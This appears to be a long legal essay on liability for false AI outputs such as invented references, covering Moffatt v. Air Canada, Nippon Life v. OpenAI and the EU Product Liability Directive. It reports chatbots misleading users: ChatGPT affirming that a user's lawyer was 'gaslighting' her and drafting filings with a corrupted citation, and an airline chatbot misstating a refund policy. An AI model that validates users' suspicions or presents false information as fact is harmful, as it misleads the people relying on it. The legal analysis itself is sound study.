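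This criticism applies less to Abbott than his language suggests, because he calls the "reasonable" computer an anthropomorphism that helps people think about the problem, and he makes the supplier pay. But his test would sometimes give a different result from one that examines the firm's decisions. Suppose another assistant invents no references but corrupts one in 30, and a one-cent check would have prevented nearly all of these errors. A court that judged the assistant's acts might well find no negligence, because the careful person corrupts one in 20. A court that examined the firm's decisions would ask why it had left out the check.

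Kim's approach runs into difficulty when no single decision looks careless. The developer scored its model in the usual way. The deployer limited how long each search could run, because customers dislike waiting. The sales department mentioned errors in the terms of use, as competitors do, and the customer checked five references and found them all correct. Each can defend what they did, yet together they let an invented reference through. Selbst observes that earlier writers on AI tended to pass over negligence because no person seemed to have been negligent.

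Kim replies that courts have dealt with scattered causes before. Under the ordinary rule, a claimant must show that a particular defendant more likely than not caused the loss. If four firms are each 25 percent likely to have caused a loss of $10,000, the claimant recovers nothing. Under proportional liability, each would pay $2,500. Some legal systems also have a form of enterprise liability, in which the claimant need only prove that the firm's activity as a whole was flawed, not which part of it caused the harm.

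Enterprise liability works well when one firm made all the decisions. It works less well when several firms made them, as often happens when one company builds a model and another sells it. Proportional liability deals with uncertainty about who caused the harm, but a court must still find fault. If every firm met the standard of care, the customer bears the loss. Kim does not argue that this result is right, since she takes no side between fault and strict liability.

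### Strict liability as a way out

If strict liability applied without any need to prove a defect, the firm would pay for the harm its assistant caused, whether or not a careful person or a rival system would have made the same error. A court would not have to choose between those two standards.

Strict liability could lead firms to take sensible precautions without a court having to work out what they are. For example, if paying for every invented reference costs a firm an average of 20 cents per reference, it will add a one-cent search to save money. A court applying negligence would have to find out that the search existed and what it cost, which the firm is much better placed to know. If no precaution existed, the firm would still have to include the cost of the harm in its price, so the customers who benefit from the product would share that cost instead of it falling on whoever received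 a false reference.

*Just Strict Liability*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, makes a moral argument for strict liability. It holds that people owe one another a kind of care that requires human perception and understanding. Someone who hands this work to a machine has knowingly given up the ability to provide that care, and should compensate anyone the machine harms, even if using it was reasonable. The argument is persuasive for a person falsely accused by a robot journalist, one of the article's examples, because that person never agreed to deal with a machine. It is less persuasive for a customer who chose to buy an AI research assistant.

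Abbott's main argument against strict liability is that it can slow the spread of safer machines. Imagine two cars that each travel 10 billion miles. A person drives one and causes a death every 100 million miles, while a computer drives the other and causes one every billion miles:

| | Deaths |
|---|---|
| One person and one computer | 100 + 10 = 110 |
| One person and a computer ten times safer | 100 + 1 = 101 |
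| Two of the original computers | 10 + 10 = 20 |

Replacing the human driver with a computer saves 90 lives, but making the computer ten times safer saves only 9 more. If the computer's maker pays for every accident while a human driver pays only for those caused by carelessness, the computer is at a disadvantage in the market even though it is safer. The example is convincing where the machine is clearly safer, but less so for the research assistant, which does less harm than a careful person only if invented references are less than 25 times as harmful as corrupted ones.

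Diamantis adds that strict liability would dampen innovation and put domestic firms at a disadvantage internationally. The disadvantage applies mainly to firms that sell abroad, since foreign firms selling domestically would normally face the same rule.

Wagner supports strict rules for manufacturers but would still require a defect. He argues that AI is unlikely to cause more harm than systems under human control, and that a separate rule for AI products would be hard to justify. He is open to liability without a defect in a future dominated by AI, but he was writing in 2022, when far fewer people used language models. He firmly rejects strict liability for users and operators because they have little influence over what the system does and so could do little to prevent the harm.

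Wagner also considers strict liability for purely financial losses unacceptable, and most losses from false references are financial. He quotes the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who warned, in a 1931 case about accountants, of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". More than 500 publications, for example, cited the phantom article that Elsevier had made up as a formatting example, and a publisher liable to everyone who relied on it could not have predicted the number of claims.

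Even under strict liability, a court may have to decide how careless the customer was, and reduce his damages, if he could have found the error with a quick search. It also has to decide whether the system made an error. That is simple for an invented reference, because the court can check whether the work exists. It is much harder when a model's analysis of the same dispute favours the buyer on Monday and the seller on Tuesday, and an expert finds both analyses sound. Someone who followed Monday's answer and lost in court has suffered harm, but it isn't obvious that the model was wrong.

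Some legal scholars doubt that a single rule can cover all these errors. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the most capable systems urgently need regulation in advance, with experts who can investigate and reduce the risks. The article is mainly about serious physical injury, so it is less relevant to false references. Abraham and Sharkey's *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) proposes different approaches to liability for different AI harms and considers how regulation and insurance would affect them. For AI research assistants, such an approach could combine capped strict liability for invented references with negligence for miscitations and disputed advice, where people still have to argue about what a careful answer would have been.

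## Liability of developers and deployers, and the problem of proof

Someone who loses money because of a chatbot's false answer has to prove much more than that the answer was false. The best-known claimant to do so is Jake Moffatt, who won *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Moffatt read in a reply from the chatbot on Air Canada's website that a customer who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused to pay.

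The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. Each is harder to prove against the developer of a general-purpose model:

| The claimant must show | In *Moffatt* | Over an invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| A duty of care | The airline was serving a customer | The developer may never have dealt with the person who lost money |
| A false statement | Moffatt had a screenshot | Repeating the question may produce a correct answer |
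| Carelessness | The airline described no precautions | The developer can point to its tests and improvements |
| Reasonable reliance | A customer need not distrust one part of a website | Warnings, and a quick search would have exposed the error |
| Loss | The difference in fares | Often wasted time, reputation or money that the law does not compensate |

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission", because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt $650.88, plus interest and fees. (By his own figures the difference in fares was $670.88. He made two $10 mistakes in the addition.)

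The decision is a weak guide to what counts as carelessness. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers did not consider how often it was wrong or what a careful airline would have done about its errors. The chatbot may not even have been a language model. Steve Hedley, in an email discussion among legal scholars (Low, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, 2024), calls the ruling a low-level decision that analyses the problem superficially. The decision's point about responsibility is still sound, because a firm that answers customers through a program has chosen to do so.

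### A suit against a developer

The insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI to recover its legal costs. According to its complaint, filed in federal court in Illinois in March (Nippon Life, 2026), Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with the company in January 2024 and gave up her right to sue over it again. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, and her lawyer told her that she couldn't. She gave his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, which the court denied. She then used it to draft dozens of filings in a second lawsuit.

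One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway* as a 2013 decision by a federal court in South Carolina about an arbitration clause. Nippon's lawyers looked up the citation and found a Tennessee case about overtime pay. They call *Carr* a decision "that never happened", but the Illinois Supreme Court decided a case of that name in 2011, also about an arbitration clause, so the citation may be a badly corrupted reference rather than an invention.

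Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. Nippon claims that OpenAI interfered with the settlement contract, assisted an abuse of the legal process and practised law without a licence, but it does not claim negligence or product liability.

To succeed on the first claim, Nippon must show that OpenAI knew of the contract and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it. In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT does not practise law. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, describes a further argument, that a system which predicts words cannot have the required knowledge or intent. Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained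 the model and, Nippon alleges, knew of these chats through its monitoring. The judge had not ruled by 9 October 2026.

Nippon is right that OpenAI's state of mind is the one that matters, but this doesn't obviously help Nippon. Automated monitoring of a vast number of chats is very different from a person at OpenAI knowing about one insurance settlement. Causation is also doubtful. By Nippon's own account, Dela Torre wrote to her lawyer about reopening the settlement before she asked ChatGPT about his reply, so OpenAI can argue that she would have tried anyway. But she might have given up after his reply, or filed far less without ChatGPT to draft the documents.

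Even a win for Nippon might settle little about invented references, because most of the money the company spent went toward answering a large number of filings. It would have spent nearly as much if every citation had been real. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the failure was one of design, not hallucination.

### When the only loss is money

Nippon's choice of claims has the large advantage of avoiding the economic loss rule. American courts apply this rule in ordinary negligence and product liability cases, where a claimant who has suffered no injury or damage to other property cannot recover purely financial loss. In the leading Illinois case, *Moorman Manufacturing v. National Tank* (1982), the buyer of a cracked grain tank could not sue its maker in tort for the cost of repairs and lost use. Courts leave such losses to contract law because the parties can bargain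 over who bears them. Interference with a contract falls outside the rule because it exists to protect financial interests, but the claimant must prove intent.

The exception for negligent misrepresentation does not require intent. Illinois allows it against a defendant whose business is supplying information to guide others in their business dealings. A company selling a legal research tool to law firms fits that description well, but a company offering a general chatbot fits it less well because people also use the chatbot for recipes and poems. The exception also requires reliance, which excludes parties in Nippon's position. Nippon did not believe the citation to *Carr v. Gateway* and lost money proving that it was false.

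The economic loss rule doesn't bar claims for physical injury, but there is still a dispute over whether text is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate a poisonous one and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim, reasoning that product liability law covers physical things and not the ideas in a book. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the court distinguished those cases by comparing a chart to a compass and the encyclopedia to a book on how to use one.

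A chatbot's answer reads like a page of a book, but it has no human author and is generated by a program at the user's request. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which concerned a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in a chatbot app rather than the ideas it expressed. The same distinction can be applied to invented references. A claimant would do better to argue that the assistant lacks a step that looks up each reference than to argue that one sentence was untrue.

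Courts may soon have clearer cases. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a suit by a man who says that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Because he has a physical injury, he avoids the difficulty of showing harm that stops most people given a false reference. At least eight American states are also suing OpenAI, under consumer protection laws, according to Japan Today's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*.

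### The new European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage caused by defective products and defines software as a product. It covers products first placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected this date in May 2026 because the original wording, "after 9 December", left products marketed on that day under neither the old law nor the new.

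A chatbot already on sale stays under the old 1985 directive unless someone substantially modifies it. An update can count as a substantial modification, for instance if it changes the product's performance in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee and increases the risk. Routine updates may not qualify, so courts could keep applying the old law to existing products for some time.

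Suppose a firm sells a health chatbot under its own name, the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug and cites an invented trial in support, and a patient who follows the advice is poisoned. The patient can sue the firm, because the directive treats a company that puts its name on a product as a manufacturer. If the underlying model was a defective component, the patient can also sue the model's developer, and can recover the whole loss from either company. The patient must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

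A product is still defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, but it is also defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires. Under the recitals of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, defectiveness depends on safety, not fitness for use. A research assistant that invents history papers is a poor product but may be perfectly safe. Under the recitals, a manufacturer is also liable for harm when it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

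The recitals also create a difficulty for the patient, because they treat software as a product, even when people use it over the internet, but exclude "information", such as e-books. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product after it mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The chatbot's maker could argue that its advice is also information. The better answer is probably that the software itself malfunctioned, since it never checked the dose or the trial against any record. No court has yet decided this under the new directive.

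Proof is where the directive helps most. Once the patient has made the claim plausible, the court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence, including summaries that it has to compile for the purpose. Several presumptions then apply, all of which the firm can rebut:

| If the patient shows that | The court presumes |
|---|---|
| The firm failed to disclose evidence as ordered | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | A defect |
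| An obvious malfunction caused the damage | A defect |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever is likely (a defect, causation or both) |

The last presumption suits language models, because the recitals give machine learning as an example of the complexity that makes proof difficult. The patient does not have to explain how the model works. A firm can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though some countries may restrict this defence. The defence would be hopeless for invented references, because researchers have been counting them since 2023.

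### The losses it leaves out

The directive compensates only human beings, and only for three kinds of damage: death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. It covers financial losses only when they result from such damage, such as the poisoned patient's lost wages.

Most of those in the cases above would therefore recover nothing under the directive. Moffatt lost only money, and Nippon is a company. A lawyer fined over an invented case has suffered no injury, and neither has a scholar credited with a paper she didn't write. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves the client to bear an AI agent's losses, but the directive does not cover lost money. These claimants keep any rights they have under national contract, negligence or defamation law, but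 they must meet the ordinary burden of proof.

A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped some of them by making evidence about high-risk systems easier to obtain and by letting courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had led to the AI system's output. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law, including claims for financial loss where that law allows them. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

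Members of the European Parliament argued about reviving it on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens want a new liability law, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari considers the EU's AI Act sufficient. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. That example undersells her case, because the Product Liability Directive already covers exploding chargers. The stronger argument for a new law is the person who loses money and cannot prove why. Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among several firms with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

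EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write the Product Liability Directive into national law. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) announced that the law had passed. The German rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria is late, and as of 4 December its government had not yet put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A directive does not by itself create duties between private parties, so until Austria acts, a claimant there has to rely on existing Austrian law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the Austrian wording allows.

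### When the error does not come back

Suppose a claimant's evidence is a screenshot of a false answer, and the firm's lawyer types the same question into the chatbot in front of the judge and gets a correct one. The correct answer proves very little against the claimant. If the chatbot answers that question falsely 2 percent of the time, the lawyer had a 98 percent chance of getting a correct answer even if the claimant is telling the truth.

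The claimant would need 149 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one more false answer:

1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ = 0.95

A long run of correct answers does not prove that a chatbot is reliable either. A chatbot that errs 2 percent of the time has a 13 percent chance of answering 100 questions in a row correctly (0.98¹⁰⁰). A hundred correct answers in a row are good evidence that the error rate is below about 3 percent, but even a 1 percent error rate can do a lot of harm in a product used by millions.

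All this assumes that both sides are testing the same system. As with the engineering test in which Claude Opus 5 gave very different results a day later, the answers can change while the model's name stays the same. So the claimant needs the firm's records, and different records establish different things:

| Record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| The logged reply and its time | That the firm's system produced those words |
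| The whole conversation and the deployer's hidden instructions | Whether the user or the deployer led the model towards the error |
| Documents found by search | Whether the model misread a good source or repeated a bad one |
| Model version and settings | Which system to test |
| Random seed, software, hardware and batch | In some cases, an exact replay |
| Repeated trials on the same version | How often the error occurs |

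The first row matters most for the individual claimant, because a log shows what happened even if it never happens again. An exact replay confirms that the log is genuine, but it does not show whether a careful firm would have prevented the result.

Nippon tried a version of the repeated trial. Its lawyers asked ChatGPT whether it was familiar with *Carr v. Gateway*, and the reply gave the same volume, page and year as Dela Torre's filing. A model making up the details afresh would be unlikely to produce the same page by chance, so this is fairly good evidence that her citation came from ChatGPT. But if ChatGPT searched the web, it might have found her filing, and the match would show only that it can copy. The record of that chat should show whether it did. An error that a model repeats to everyone is easier to prove than one it makes once, but it doesn't necessarily reflect more carelessness.

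The EU's disclosure rule covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a firm that deleted its logs after 30 days may have nothing to hand over. If the law required the product to keep logs and it couldn't, the court presumes a defect. The AI Act requires this of high-risk systems, but an ordinary chatbot is not normally one, and Stanciuc notes that the EU has delayed a core part of the Act. Data protection law also gives firms a legitimate reason to delete conversations. A reasonable compromise would be for firms to preserve a conversation as soon as a user complains about it, and for users to save their own copies. Moffatt's screenshot was enough because Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

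### From an error rate to one person's loss

Repeated trials can show that a product is worse than it should be. They may still fail to show that this particular claimant would have been better off with a better product. Suppose a firm left out a precaution, and 10,000 people used the product. If the precaution prevents some errors and adds none, the chance that its absence caused any one person's false answer is

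1 − r₁/r₀

where r₀ is the error rate without the precaution and r₁ the rate with it. The claimant has to show that this is more than half:

| False answers without the precaution | With it | Chance that its absence caused a given one | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 75% | Yes |
| 200 | 100 | 50% | No |
| 200 | 120 | 40% | No |

If the only evidence is statistical, people can recover for a missing precaution only if it would have cut errors by more than half. In the last row, the firm pays nobody, even though its carelessness caused 80 false answers. In the first row, it may have to pay all 200 people, including 50 who would have received a false answer anyway. American courts face the same problem in toxic chemical cases, where claimants often have to show that exposure more than doubled the risk of a disease. Some judges also hesitate to find a defendant liable on a percentage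 alone, without evidence about the individual.

A claimant can test whether a lookup would have caught an invented reference by taking the reference from the log and searching for it in the index that the firm should have used. If the index has no such work, the lookup would very probably have caught this error, however well it performs on average. No similar test is possible when the missing precaution is better training, because a retrained model is a different model and nobody can know how it would have answered the claimant's question that day.

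A claim over an unstable answer is harder still to prove. Suppose a model favours the buyer in 70 percent of runs and the seller in 30, on a question where the law is unsettled. A user who was told "seller", sued and lost can show with repeated trials that the answer was unreliable, but a perfectly stable model might have told everyone "seller". His best complaint is that the firm presented a close call as a settled one. He then has to prove that he would not have sued if the reply had disclosed how often the answer changed. He can't prove that with a log, but he might with evidence of what he did at the time. Moffatt's prompt application and persistent emails convinced the tribunal that the refund had mattered to the decision to fly.

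### Warnings and terms of use

Almost every chatbot comes with a notice that it can make mistakes. The notice may limit what the user can claim from the firm if it is a term of their contract. It may also serve as a warning that makes the user's reliance unreasonable, as it helped to do in *Walters v. OpenAI*.

The contract is a limited defence. It binds only the people who agreed to it, so OpenAI's terms with Dela Torre do not stop Nippon from suing. Under the EU directive, a firm cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person. In Britain a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and it can exclude liability for other losses only where that is reasonable or, with consumers, fair. The firm also has to produce the terms. Air Canada relied on conditions that it never showed the tribunal, so Rivers disregarded them. Low wondered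 what the conditions were and whether they would have been enforceable against a consumer anyway.

These warnings are more useful to some users than to others. A lawyer told to "check important information" can look up a case in seconds, but a patient may have no way to check a dose except by asking the doctor whose fee she was trying to avoid. A warning properly shifts responsibility to the user when it is specific and the user sees it in time and can act on it without unreasonable effort or expense.

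A warning is a much less convincing defence when the firm could have prevented the error more cheaply than its users. At the made-up prices from the earlier examples, 10,000 users who each check one reference for $1 spend $10,000 in total, while a firm that looks up the same references at one cent each spends $100. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which many US courts follow, says that for products generally, a warning is no substitute for designing out a danger when the firm can reasonably do so. Under the EU's recitals, a warning is likewise not enough to make a defective product safe. A firm that knows its assistant invents references and could add a lookup, but adds only a warning at the bottom of the screen, should not expect much protection from that warning.

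Some errors have no such remedy, and for these a good warning may be the best precaution. A deployer could run a legal question five times and tell the user that the answers split three to two. This takes about five times as much computing but, unlike a permanent notice, gives the user information about his own question.

A firm's promises also affect how much weight its warnings deserve. Kalish points out that in the Nippon case OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a helpful tool that "advances access to justice", while also arguing that it does not give legal advice. Nippon says that OpenAI changed its terms in October 2025 to forbid people from using ChatGPT to provide tailored legal advice, and it treats the absence of an earlier ban as significant. American evidence rules generally prevent a claimant from using a later safety measure to prove earlier negligence or a defect, because firms might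 otherwise hesitate to make improvements. OpenAI could argue that the new terms were such a measure. In any case, a ban in the terms does little if the product still drafts motions for anyone who asks.

### Technical standards as evidence

A firm accused of carelessness will often reply that it followed a recognised standard. In negligence, this is evidence of care but not conclusive, for the same reason that following an industry's ordinary practice isn't. Its value depends on what the standard requires. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in 2023, requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks and review its work, but sets no maximum rate of invented references. Certification therefore doesn't show that anyone checked a particular reference, just as Sullivan & Cromwell's sensible AI policy did not ensure that anyone had looked up the cases.

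Standards can also count against a firm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists "confabulation" (its word for hallucination) among the main risks in its 2024 guidance on generative AI, so a developer can hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable. Under the EU directive, breaking mandatory safety rules creates a presumption against a firm, but obeying them does not make it immune from liability unless the legal requirement itself caused the defect.

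A more useful standard for these disputes would define what counts as an invented reference, fix the questions and the number of runs, and require new results for each version of the product. The pass marks in the citation studies show how much the results depend on that definition. A claimant could then rely on the firm's own figure for the version he used, instead of having to run the same question 149 times on a retired model.
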